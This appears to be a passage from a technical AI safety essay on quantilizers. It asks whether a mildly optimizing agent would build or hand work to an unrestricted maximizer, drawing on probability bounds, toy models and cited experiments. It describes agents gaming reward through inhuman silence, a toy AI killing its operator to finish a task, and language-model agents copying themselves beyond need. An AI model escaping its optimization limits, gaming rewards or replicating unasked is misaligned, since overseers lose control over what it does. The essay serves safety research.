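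Yudkowsky's post also suggests a reason to leave the thermostat out. Saying that a coin "wants" to land heads predicts no more than saying that it always lands heads. Talk of optimization is useful when we can predict where a process will end up but not the steps it will take, and a thermostat's steps are easy to predict. However, Yudkowsky acknowledges that this depends on the observer, and a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain step by step. M would then shrink as the people or systems checking for it got smarter, which is an awkward property for a safety concept.

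### Persistence against obstacles

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks instead at how a system responds to interference. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate qualifies, because it still arrives at the right answer if someone overwrites the estimate halfway through. Billiard balls aren't an optimizing system, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Nor is a bottle cap, which keeps water in but doesn't bring spilled water back.

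The definition allows for degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if someone nudges it, but a barrier will stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the barrier no longer stops it. Flint concludes that there is a continuous gradient between systems that optimize and systems that don't.

To apply the test to M, we would carry out the plan and then get in its way, by hiding the paint, cutting off the money or switching off the original agent. A thermostat fails as soon as someone unplugs it, while a helper that finds another supplier and another power source is much further up the scale. The test also identifies systems that a search for maximizers could miss. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a self-copying paperclip machine could be "insanely dangerous" without being anywhere near a maximizer.

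Persistence doesn't distinguish a strong optimizer from a mild one. A quantilizer that makes a new draw each morning would also get the car painted if rain ruined the first coat. A program that prints the highest-scoring plan and then halts doesn't persist at all, though that plan may be the most extreme one available.

Armstrong tried something similar in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016). To grade how much information processing a robot has, he imagined adding guards, rival agents and alternative ways to get a paperclip. The scale runs from a robot that picks a door at random to one that the main AI has moved into and controls completely. He thought the attempt would probably fail "without something more".

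### Whether the limit carries over

Neither bits nor persistence covers the part of the definition about the original agent's limit. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a 2023 post by Diffractor, puts that part first. In the commenter's view, a stable agent almost never follows a plan that gets around its own protection against pushing a flawed score too far, for instance by making an optimizer that doesn't randomize. The commenter adds that hard tasks usually need new optimization procedures, which by default won't have this protection.

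Used alone, the test is too strict, because even a thermostat would fail it for lacking a random step. A theorem in Diffractor's post helps specify what should carry over, though the rest of the post is about whether an agent would keep its own randomness.

### The Crappy Optimizer Theorem

Let a selection process be anything that takes a scoring function f over a set of options and picks an option. Let S(f) be the score of the option it picks. Diffractor asks what a process that "doesn't try as hard" as a maximizer could look like, and lists four conditions that seem reasonable for it:

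1. Adding a constant c to every option's score adds c to S(f).
2. Multiplying every score by a number a ≥ 0 multiplies S(f) by a.
3. S(f + g) ≤ S(f) + S(g), so the process does at least as well in total if it can optimize two scores separately.
4. If no option scores above zero, S(f) isn't above zero either.

A reader noticed that condition 4 always holds, because a process can't pick an option with a positive score if there isn't one.

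The theorem states that if a process meets the conditions, there is a set Ψ of probability distributions over the options such that, for every f, S(f) is the highest expected score of any distribution in Ψ. The process therefore scores exactly what a maximizer would score if it could choose only from Ψ. Conversely, any closed set of distributions that contains all mixtures of its members gives scores that meet the conditions.

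Diffractor warns readers not to read too much into this, and strongly advises them to work out which assumption their favourite non-maximizing process breaks. A satisficer breaks condition 1. For example, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 takes an option worth 9.5 if it considers that option before one worth 20. If both scores drop by 1, it rejects the first option, now worth 8.5, and takes the second, now worth 19. Softmax, a rule that picks options with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores, breaks condition 2, because doubling the scores makes it favour the best option more strongly.

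A quantilizer's expected score fits the theorem's form. Its Ψ is the set of distributions that satisfy the cost bound for every cost function. This set contains only γ when q = 1 and grows as q shrinks. Since even this mild agent acts like a maximizer over some set, the definition of a strong optimizer has to depend on how large the set is.

This makes the inheritance test more exact. A helper keeps its maker's limit if it never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. The thermostat passes on each switching decision because a person minding the heater would nearly always do the same. The route-finder passes for a 0.1-quantilizer if at least one driver in ten would take the shortest route. A solver that composes a message no human would write fails. The agent without its random step also fails, unless γ gives the top plan a probability of at least q.

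The test works only where γ covers the helper's options, and a record of how people paint cars contains nothing about share trading. If designers extended γ to human traders, most of what a hired trader does would be ordinary enough to pass, but a firm whose software searches for trades that no person would think of might fail. Designers who want to remove M from the base distribution would have to decide such cases in advance. They may be unable to do so for the model trained on the metric, because the answer depends on what the network learns.

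## The argument that a quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer

When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it accepted that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. But maximizing, it said, "is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize". If handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will avoid it, even if it would yield the most expected utility.

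MIRI applies the same reasoning to two other dangers. A quantilizer asked to cure cancer is less likely to lower the cancer rate by spreading another fatal illness, and less likely to seize control of resources, as long as such plans are "bizarre", meaning only that they have low probability under γ. In this argument, building a maximizer is just another high-scoring plan that people rarely carry out.

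The remark that a maximizer would quantilize badly supports the argument less than it seems to. A satisficer needs something to reach its threshold, and a maximizer can do that on its behalf. Quantilizing, however, is a way of drawing a plan, and a maximizer would do it badly because it would give the top plan a probability of 1. But that would deter only an agent that wanted its successor to quantilize, and nothing in Taylor's definition makes a quantilizer want this. A quantilizer ranks plans by expected proxy utility, and a plan that hands the work to a maximizer may well rank first. The argument therefore depends on such plans having a low probability under γ.

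According to Yudkowsky on Arbital, the key idea is that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy" to turn itself into a maximizer, or to adopt a plan to build a stronger optimizer, as it is to carry on as before. He cautiously described quantilization as a "weird idea" that might be incremental progress towards reflectively stable mild optimization.

### The bound on drawing from M

Let γ(M) be the total probability under γ of all the plans in M, and let Q(M) be the chance that the quantilizer draws one of them. Adding up the cap on single actions, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, gives

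Q(M) = Σ Q(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)/q = γ(M)/q, summed over all plans a in M.

The same result follows from the cost bound. If every plan in M has cost 1 and every other plan has cost 0, the expected cost is the probability of drawing a plan from M.

The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are in M. This is a strength, because it is hard to say what belongs in it. But designers do need some estimate of γ(M) to know whether the bound is low enough to be reassuring.

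The quantilizer reaches the bound whenever all of M fits into the top fraction q, because each plan in M then gets its full γ(a)/q. If every plan in M ranks above all other plans, this happens as long as γ(M) is no more than q. If γ(M) is greater than q, plans from M fill the whole top fraction and the quantilizer is certain to draw one. So when M ranks highest,

Q(M) = min(1, γ(M)/q).

This is the worst case. Suppose instead that some ordinary plans, with total probability h under γ, outrank everything in M. If h is at least q, the quantilizer never draws from M. Otherwise, these plans leave at most q − h of the top q for M. The chance of drawing from M is still γ(M)/q if all of M fits, and lower if it doesn't. In the garage, a program that takes a week to write would rank below an ordinary paint job if the customer wants the car by evening.

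Designers can't count on that, though. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives a general reason to expect M to rank near the top, since a maximizer of U should achieve at least as much expected U as a milder agent. It is safer to assume that M ranks highest and rely on γ(M) being small. If γ(M) is zero, the quantilizer never builds a maximizer, whatever q is.

### Ten plans in ten thousand

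Suppose the garage's base distribution now covers 10,000 equally likely plans. Ten of them, or 0.1%, launch a maximizer. These ten have the highest expected proxy utility, and each has a cost of 1,000. The other 9,990 have a cost of 0. An agent that imitates γ launches a maximizer in one of every thousand jobs on average, so its expected cost is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the best 1,000 plans. Ten of those launch a maximizer, so the chance of picking one is 1%. Lowering q raises this chance because it removes harmless plans and keeps the ten dangerous ones.

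| q | Number of plans in the draw | Chance of launching a maximizer | Expected cost | Limit set by the cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The cost bound holds in every row, yet the agents in the last two rows build the maximizer every time. In the last row the expected cost is well below the limit, but only because no plan on the list costs more than 1,000. The theorem limits the quantilizer's expected cost to a multiple of γ's, and when that multiple is 1,000, a 1-in-1,000 risk under γ can become a certainty under the quantilizer.

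MIRI's conclusion that a quantilizer will avoid delegating therefore needs a condition, because launching a maximizer is rare only if γ(M) is much smaller than q. Most people would call a one-in-a-thousand plan bizarre, but that alone doesn't make γ(M) small enough.

If designers assume that M ranks highest and will tolerate a launch chance of δ, they need q to be at least γ(M)/δ. Here a tolerance of 1% requires a q of at least 0.1. A tolerance of one in a million would require a q of 1,000, but q cannot exceed 1, and even at q = 1 the quantilizer is an imitator that launches a maximizer once in a thousand jobs.

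*Embedded Agency* sets q in a similar way, dividing the expected error under the trusted distribution by the level of risk that designers will accept. It also warns that designers can keep adjusting q in ways that seem to improve performance but add risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose the garage tries q = 0.1 on 50 jobs. The chance of seeing no maximizer is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the owners like the results and lower q to 0.001, the next job launches one.

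The change is a little less abrupt if the agent only approximates a quantilizer. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the obvious way to do this, which is to draw several plans from a model trained on human behaviour and keep the best. With the garage's 10,000 plans, keeping the best of 10 draws gives a 1% chance of launching a maximizer. The chance rises to 9.5% with 100 draws, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000.

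The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. One commenter replied that this is the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't sample from such a model, in cases where the training distribution really is safe and the task needs little filtering. Both are right in the garage example, where a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has ten times the imitator's risk but a hundredth of the maximizer's.

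### Hard tasks and repeated draws

Few designers would deliberately choose a q as small as 0.0001, but they could end up with one if they set a standard of success instead of setting q. If only one plan in 10,000 meets the standard, an agent that draws from the plans that meet it is a 0.0001-quantilizer.

*The murderous shortcut*, another forum post, has a toy model of how a very rare action can come to dominate such a draw. An AI has to build a Lego tower of N bricks in a row while a human operator stands nearby. At each step it has four options:

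- place a normal brick, with probability 1/4;
- place a wobbly brick, with probability 1/4;
- do nothing, with probability just under 1/2;
- press a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick, with probability 10^−20.

The agent picks at random among the action sequences that complete the tower, keeping their relative probabilities. If wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones, killing the operator barely helps, and the tower would need roughly 10^20 bricks before the agent became likely to kill the operator.

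In the other version of the game, the operator is clumsy and will knock the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. Once he is dead, wobbly bricks work too, which doubles the chance that a random next step is usable. So if the tower gets finished, the odds that the agent killed him roughly double with each extra brick. At 75 bricks, the agent is more than 99% likely to kill him. To keep the operator of a 1,000-brick tower safe, safety training would have to reduce the probability of pressing the button at each step to about 2^−1000.

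The model leaves out a lot, including human oversight and the way real systems search for plans. But launching a maximizer could resemble pressing the button in the second version. The post compares pressing the button to an AI copying itself onto 1,000 servers, which gives it many more ways to succeed for as long as the copies run. A maximizer working on the same task could likewise make plans succeed that would otherwise have failed. Plans in M would then only have to make up most of the successful plans, rather than outrank all the others as they do in the garage.

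None of this violates the bound. A random sequence of 75 steps completes the tower about once in 10^42 tries, so the effective q is about 10^−42. Dividing even a tiny γ(M) by that q gives a number far above 1, so the bound places no limit on the probability of M.

"Rarely" also refers to a single draw, and a garage does many jobs. With q = 0.1 and a fresh draw for each car, the chance of launching a maximizer at least once in 100 jobs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For an agent that imitates γ, it is about 10%. One launch is enough, because the maximizer continues to exist after the job is done.

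An agent that draws every small step separately might not need a plan from M. Suppose a trading system either buys or sells one share each minute, and each choice has a probability of 1/2 under γ. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. The right sequence of trades would launch a maximizer. A quantilizer that draws each trade independently has no particular tendency to produce that sequence, but the cap on each trade doesn't rule it out, because no choice can be more than twice as likely as it is under γ. A cap on the whole sequence would make it extremely unlikely, since the sequence has a probability of only 2^−1,000,000 under γ.

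### A satisficer with the same plans

A satisficer choosing from the garage's 10,000 plans, with a threshold that admits the same best 1,000, could launch a maximizer any fraction of the time, even though only ten of the 1,000 plans do so. If it considers the easiest plan first, and that plan is to launch a maximizer, it launches one every time and its expected cost is 1,000. If it considers a careful paint job first, it never launches one. Ease affects a quantilizer's choice only through γ, because people may choose easy plans more often.

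A satisficer has the same protection as the quantilizer if it draws plans at random from γ until one reaches its threshold, then carries out that plan. It picks each of the 1,000 acceptable plans with equal probability, as the 0.1-quantilizer does, so its chance of launching a maximizer is also 1%. The protection therefore comes from using γ to choose among the acceptable plans, not from the modest target. The definition of satisficing doesn't specify how to make that choice.

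Raising the threshold weakens the protection just as lowering q does. If the threshold is so high that only the ten maximizer plans reach it, even a satisficer that samples from γ will launch a maximizer every time.

### Ranking and selection

A quantilizer ranks plans by expected proxy utility, and its selection rule then sets the probability of drawing each plan. In the garage, all ten plans that launch a maximizer are at the top of the ranking. The 0.1-quantilizer is unlikely to launch one only because its selection rule spreads the choice over 990 other plans as well. If someone lowers q to 0.001, the agent's goal and ranking stay the same, but it launches a maximizer every time.

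Yudkowsky's phrase therefore accurately describes what a quantilizer does but is misleading about what it prefers. A quantilizer's rule limits how often it builds a maximizer, and a satisficer's rule doesn't. But a quantilizer still ranks a maximizer as the best thing it could build. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* says that a quantilizing agent has "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents.

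One advantage of restraint through selection is that a very high score can't override it. If launching a maximizer suddenly scored a million times as much, the 0.1-quantilizer's chance of doing it would still be 1%, because the draw depends only on the order of the plans. By contrast, an agent that adds a fixed bonus for humanlike plans to the utility, then takes the plan with the highest total, will launch the maximizer for certain if its utility is high enough to outweigh the bonus. Apart from quantilization, every published method of combining optimization with imitation that Carey knew of in 2019 used some weighted sum of the two. Carey warned that such methods can incur arbitrarily severe losses when the goal contains errors.

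Carey also used three simulated tasks to test whether quantilizing limits the harm from a flawed ranking. One was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. The true score subtracted a penalty for this trick. In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximize the proxy score did well on the proxy but badly on the true score, and the quantilizers got better true scores. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat a plain imitator at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two tasks. None of these agents could build another agent, so the results support quantilizing only as a check on the quantilizer's own actions.

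Designers could instead include a penalty in U for launching a maximizer. If the penalty were large enough, the ten plans would fall to the bottom of the ranking, and even a 0.0001-quantilizer would never draw them. But the designers would then have to define U in a way that identifies the plans in M, and the bound holds without this.

What the selection rule restrains also depends on whether the agent draws plans or outcomes. Taylor's quantilizer draws an action or plan, so launching a maximizer counts as one plan with a probability of 0.1%, however extreme its results. The version on Arbital takes the outcomes expected if the AI does nothing and aims for a random one from the top fraction. Yudkowsky writes that such an agent will actively avoid narrowing down the future too much, even if doing so would lead to very high utility.

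Quantilizing over outcomes gives much stronger protection against a maximizer. Suppose that galaxies full of pink cars have a one in a trillion chance of appearing if the AI does nothing. A 0.1-quantilizer over outcomes could then bring them about with a probability of at most one in 100 billion, whether it painted the cars itself or built a maximizer to do it. But the same cap applies to good outcomes. Yudkowsky notes that if good long-run outcomes are already very improbable, this kind of quantilizer would apparently choose policies that fall short of them. For example, it could not effectively aim for a cure that nobody was close to finding.

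## How likely the base distribution is to contain such plans

A quantilizer's chance of drawing a plan from M is at most γ(M)/q, so designers need an estimate of γ(M) to judge whether a given q is safe. The estimate depends on the source of γ, which could be a mathematical prior that favours short programs, a record of what people do, or a language model trained on what people write. In all three cases, the evidence is mostly arguments, with few measurements.

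### How selection favours M

The cap of γ(M)/q is a worst case. To find the actual chance, let T be the top fraction q of the base distribution. Drawing from the top fraction is the same as drawing from γ on the condition that the plan is in T. Leaving aside any plan that straddles the cutoff, Bayes' rule gives

Q(M) = γ(M | T) = γ(M) · γ(T | M) / q.

Here γ(T | M) is the chance that a random plan from M is in the top fraction. If plans in M do no better than other plans, this chance is q, and the quantilizer is as likely to pick a plan from M as a random draw from γ is. If every plan in M is in the top fraction, the formula gives the worst case again.

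A harder task leaves fewer plans that succeed, so q is smaller for an agent that draws only from the successful ones. M then makes up a larger share of those plans, unless its success rate falls just as fast. It probably falls more slowly, because a strong optimizer keeps searching until it finds something that works. Suppose γ(M) is one in a million and half the plans in M succeed however hard the task is. M's share is then 0.05% when q is one in a thousand, and 5% when q is one in 100,000.

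| Ordinary plans that succeed | q | M's share of the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000015 | 33% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000005 | 99.8% |

The steady success rate of one half is only an assumption, since even a strong optimizer would fail at a hard enough task. But the quantilizer will still come to draw M most of the time if M's success rate falls much more slowly than that of ordinary plans as the task gets harder.

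Thomas Kwa's Lego game in *The murderous shortcut* shows how suddenly such plans can come to dominate. In the version with the clumsy operator, if the tower gets finished, the odds that the AI killed the operator along the way are roughly 4p · 2^N, where N is the number of bricks and p is the chance of pressing the button at each step. With p at 10^−20, the probability that the AI killed him rises from about 0.005% for 50 bricks to 60% for 65.

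Kwa found similar results in several variants. In one, the operator knocks the tower over only some of the time. In another, the AI can press the button only on its first turn, which most closely matches launching a maximizer at the start of a job. The odds of a killing are still about 750 to 1 at 75 bricks. Kwa thinks basic safety training could deal with a button that is useful only once, but is much less likely to work when pressing the button makes more of the later actions succeed.

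### Simple priors

A simple prior gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2^−n. Few people would trust such a distribution, but it is easy to define and shows what a quantilizer would draw without human data to guide it.

One forum commenter argues that simple priors don't clearly separate policies that create optimizers from other policies, so there is always a region at the top of the ranking where "create an optimizer" makes up most of the probability. Program length is a reason to expect this. A plan that solves a hard task directly has to contain the solution, which may be long. A program that searches for whatever scores highest on U needs only a definition of U and a search procedure, which don't get longer as the task gets harder.

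Suppose the search program takes 1,000 bits. If a direct plan for an easy task takes 300 bits, its weight is 2^700 times that of the search program. If the shortest direct plan for a hard task takes 1,500 bits, the search program's weight is 2^500 times that of the plan. So M fills the top of the ranking once the standard of success is so high that any direct plan meeting it must be longer than the search program. However, the shortest search programs try every possibility and would never finish in practice, so a usable optimizer needs more code unless the plan can call on existing software.

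Rob Bensinger made a broader argument about simple priors in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers a plan drawn at random, weighted by length, from all plans that can be written in a formal language. The plan is known only to achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a way to run fast emulations of whole human brains. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans that succeed at such a task tend to gather resources and remove threats. His argument covers dangerous plans in general, some of which might not involve a new optimizer. Kwa starts from the same view and concludes that if most plans that meet the specification are unsafe, quantilizing over them is unsafe too.

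### Whether 20 bits can name an optimizer

An early critic of quantilizers argued that a q-quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer that has to specify its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits. That is 3.3 bits for a q of 0.1, about 10 bits for 0.001, and about 20 bits for one in a million. The argument has two halves:

1. Take the best strategy that fits into n bits. Under a simple prior, it has a weight of at least 2^−(n+c) for some constant c. A quantilizer whose q is 2^−(n+c) therefore draws only strategies that score at least as well.
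2. A pseudo-random generator can produce a numbered list of strategies sampled from the base distribution. About one in every 2^n is in the top 2^−n, so the first of these almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2^n entries. An optimizer can name it with about n bits for its number, plus a constant for the generator.

The critic considered quantilizers a failure for this reason. MIRI researchers had already looked at controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had not been satisfied with that approach.

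How bad this is depends on whether 10 or 20 bits are enough to name a plan such as "train an optimizer on this score". Ten bits can pick one item from a list of 1,024, and 20 bits from a list of about a million. At eight bits per character, the phrase takes 256 bits, and working code would take far more. But an agent doesn't have to spell out a plan already on a short list. If it has 16 tools, and one of them launches another agent on the current task, four bits are enough to name that tool.

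The number of bits needed to name a plan depends on the base distribution γ. The most efficient code for draws from γ uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a plan with probability p. Ten bits are enough to name M if γ(M) is at least 1 in 1,024, and 20 bits if it is at least about one in a million. This is the same condition as γ(M) ≥ q, so the bits argument still requires an estimate of γ(M).

The equivalence is also loose at the values of q that designers would choose. If c is 100, a quantilizer needs a q of 2^−110, not 2^−10, before the first half guarantees that it matches a 10-bit optimizer. The first half also requires a base distribution that favours short programs, and one based on a record of human behaviour might give almost no weight to a short program that nobody has run.

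### Human behaviour

If γ describes what people do, γ(M) depends on which people, what task and what year. A record of car painters from 1990 would contain hardly any plans to launch a search program. Plans to become a maximizer should be rarer still. As one forum commenter pointed out, people aren't quantilizers, so a record of human behaviour wouldn't include anyone modifying themselves to stop being one. Such a record could still include people building a successor.

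Designers would struggle to confirm that γ(M) is tiny. If they check N independent records and find nothing from M, they can be 95% confident only that γ(M) is below about 3/N. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million records and would have to recognize every plan from M among them. Even then, a quantilizer with a q of 0.001 could have up to a 0.1% chance of launching a strong optimizer on each draw.

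Recent records from software development would contain many plans that launch other agents. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, users can create a subagent by asking Claude to write it. Claude then produces a file containing the subagent's name, description, tools, model and instructions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends one feature for coordinating "dozens to hundreds of agents". It also describes a default setting that lets Claude start a fork without being asked. A fork is a copy that inherits everything in the current conversation.

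Other systems work in similar ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five that can create sub-agents. In one of them, Codex CLI, the language model decides when to create a sub-agent, what task to give it and when to collect the results. *OpenSage* (2026) describes a system in which agents have a tool for creating sub-agents. The sub-agents have the same tool, so they can create more.

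Many of these helpers only review a file or explore a codebase and report back, so they would not be strong optimizers on any sensible definition. The handbook advises users to give every subagent an exact question, a list of permitted tools, success criteria and a stopping point, and never to delegate "fix everything". But people don't always follow such advice. A quantilizer that imitates programmers might draw the plan of running an agent on a task until its score stops improving, and that agent would have no q parameter to limit its optimization. If 1% of the recorded plans were like this and they scored highest, a 0.01-quantilizer would draw only these plans.

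### Language models trained on human text

A commenter on *Explained simply*, a forum post about quantilizers, suggests using a language model trained without reinforcement learning as the base distribution. This works only if the model correctly predicts the safe distribution. Even a model that does well on ordinary text may give odd answers in the region a quantilizer selects from.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers designers who tell a model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish a task, then ask it for a plan. A single sampled plan might come from someone who mistakenly believes they are good. If the designers sample many plans and keep the best, the model can imitate a biologist more capable than anyone likely to be alive, or a real biologist having the best idea of their life. It can also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. That AI's plan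 might look like ordinary research, so a search for plans that openly build an optimizer would miss it.

Sampling limits this in practice, because each extra bit of selection doubles the number of draws the designers need. The post's author expects the computing power to be better used on a larger model with more training. One reader proposed a gentler route, in which a model trains on its own good outputs and its standard for good biology slowly rises. The author wasn't much reassured, because a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous AI.

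*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a more general reason why strong outputs may come from imitated AIs. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but a sufficiently strong game in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. Likewise, the better the output people request from a good predictive model, the more likely it is to predict an AI as the author. In one test, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and then named its author as "an AI writer", although training after the initial prediction stage may have biased it towards that answer.

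The paper also estimates how improbable an output must be for the danger to arise. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to a malign superintelligence already existing. Such an AI could produce almost any observation, so the model would treat the requested output as nearly certain if the AI exists. If the combined probability of all other ways to get the output is below one in a million, the malign AI is the likelier explanation. In the Bayes formula above, this is the case where γ(T | M) is close to 1 and q is below 2γ(M), so that M makes up more than half of the draw. The training data need not contain any examples of a malign superintelligence, because the model only has to understand that one could exist.

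### Imitators that can't rule out simple behaviour

A language model may also give M more probability than the people it learned from do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent to earn more reward. Developers often keep such an agent close to a trusted base policy by limiting the KL divergence between them. The KL divergence is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over the agent's actions, where *p* is the probability the agent gives an action and *q* is the probability the base policy gives it.

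A q-quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, so its KL divergence from γ is at most log₂(1/q) bits. But an agent with only a limit on KL divergence can exceed that 1/q cap on some actions, as long as the average log probability ratio stays within the limit.

Cohen and colleagues consider a base policy that is an ideal Bayesian imitator. It starts with every computable theory of how the trusted people behave, gives shorter theories more weight, and updates on the people's actions. The argument has four steps:

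1. In a new situation, the imitator can't be sure what the people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that they would never take.
2. A reward-seeking agent can find those actions and amplify them.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions.
4. An imitator that favours short theories is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

The proof takes any theory of how the people behave and adds a clause: when event E first happens, start searching for actions that score highly on U. In the garage, E might be the first order for a pink bus. Until that order arrives, the two theories make identical predictions, so no earlier data can tell them apart. If the clause adds Δ bits to the theory, the imitator still gives the altered theories at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight. Δ covers the descriptions of U and E, a number that depends on the target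 score and the history so far, and a constant for the search code.

This gives γ(M) a lower bound, because a policy that starts searching for high scores has become a strong optimizer. The bound holds even if no human would ever behave that way. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and this provably happens extremely slowly.

The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer that draws whole plans from this imitator. If its q is 2^−Δ or less, the cap allows it to follow the searching policy. A quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy utility that its cap allows, so it would score at least as well as that policy. But Δ could easily be hundreds of bits. At 200 bits, q would have to be below 10^−60, so the theorem by itself does not show that a 0.1-quantilizer would score that well. Other plans in M may be far more probable than 2^−Δ, and the theorem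 gives no upper limit on their probability.

The authors then ran an experiment in which one copy of the language model Mixtral played a student and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent's reward depended on that score. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The authors gave the agent a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation.

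With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used many of them early to establish a pattern of mutual silence, after which each further silence used very few. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent learned to stay silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations.

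A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This behaviour is apparently much more likely from the model than from the people in its training data. If the same is true of plans to launch an optimizer, designers who estimate γ(M) from human records will set q too low.

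The experiment doesn't show that it is true of them. The agent never built another optimizer, and the paper acknowledges that step 3 wasn't tested, since silence is simple but not because it is optimal. The experiment did confirm that an agent can redirect a model towards simple, inhuman behaviour with only a small KL divergence.

They also propose a different imitator, to which the theorem does not apply. It considers every theory that is still plausible and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. With high probability, it is never more likely to take an action than the trusted people are. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

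### Whether limited agents build others unprompted

No published experiment appears to test whether a quantilizer, or any other deliberately limited agent, builds an unlimited one without being asked. Tests of ordinary language models come closest. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), researchers gave agents no task, and some immediately set themselves projects, including a system for managing knowledge and a study of ant colonies, neither of which is a new agent.

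*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) tested whether 21 language-model agents would copy themselves without being told to. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of computers. In one task, it had to bring a heavy workload back to a healthy level, and adding copies of itself was a normal way to do this. Over 10 trials of this task, Claude Sonnet 4 never created more copies than it needed, while Qwen-2.5-72b did every time.

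The results changed when an outside process kept shutting down copies and the agent had to keep its service available. Claude Sonnet 4 then created too many copies in 90% of trials, and Qwen-2.5-72b in none. In the workload task, Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding the agents from using the cluster's resources. The share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself fell from 90% to 20%, but for Qwen3-32b without its reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 90%.

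These copies were instances of the same service under the same instructions, so they don't count as stronger optimizers. But the results suggest that designers can't use a single figure for how often a model launches other agents, because the same model's rate can go from zero to 90% when the task changes.

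## When the cost bound still holds after a successor takes over

Designers might infer γ(M) from how well the proxy utility U matches the true utility V, instead of estimating it directly. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* argued that if U is close to V on average across the base distribution, plans that build harmful optimizers must be rare in that distribution, because each would open a large gap between U and V. The commenter concluded that an ordinary quantilizer is reflectively stable, in the sense that it almost never follows a plan that gets around its own protection.

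Let U(a) and V(a) be the expected proxy utility and true utility of everything that follows from plan a. Suppose the average gap between them under γ is at most ε:

Σ γ(a) · |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε, summed over all plans a.

Suppose also that the gap is at least L for every plan in M. Then:

1. The plans in M contribute at least L · γ(M) to the average gap.
2. No other plan contributes less than zero, so L · γ(M) ≤ ε, and therefore γ(M) ≤ ε/L.
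3. A q-quantilizer makes M at most 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, so Q(M) ≤ ε/(qL).

With ε = 1, L = 1,000 and q = 0.01, the chance of launching a harmful optimizer is at most one in 1,000 for a plan drawn from the base distribution and at most one in ten for a plan chosen by the quantilizer. The garage with ten dangerous plans in 10,000 reaches both limits exactly. Few people would call an agent stable if it had a one in ten chance of launching a maximizer. Lowering the quantilizer's limit to one in a million with the same q and L would require ε = 0.00001.

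The limit gets tighter as the harm gets worse. If a galaxy-painting maximizer creates a gap of a trillion instead of 1,000, then with an ε of 1 the quantilizer can launch it at most once in ten billion draws. But this reassurance depends entirely on the premise that ε is 1, which at those stakes requires the base distribution to launch such a maximizer at most once in a trillion draws.

One advantage of the argument is that nobody has to decide which devices count as strong optimizers. A route-finder that leaves U and V close together, for example, needs no limit. This also makes the result weaker than the commenter's own definition of stability, since the quantilizer could keep building unlimited optimizers as long as they did little harm.

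### A base distribution that always rewrites the agent

Another commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose every plan in γ starts by rewriting the quantilizer as something else, such as a maximizer. Then γ(M) and Q(M) are both 1 for every q, so even the mildest setting, q = 1, gives no protection.

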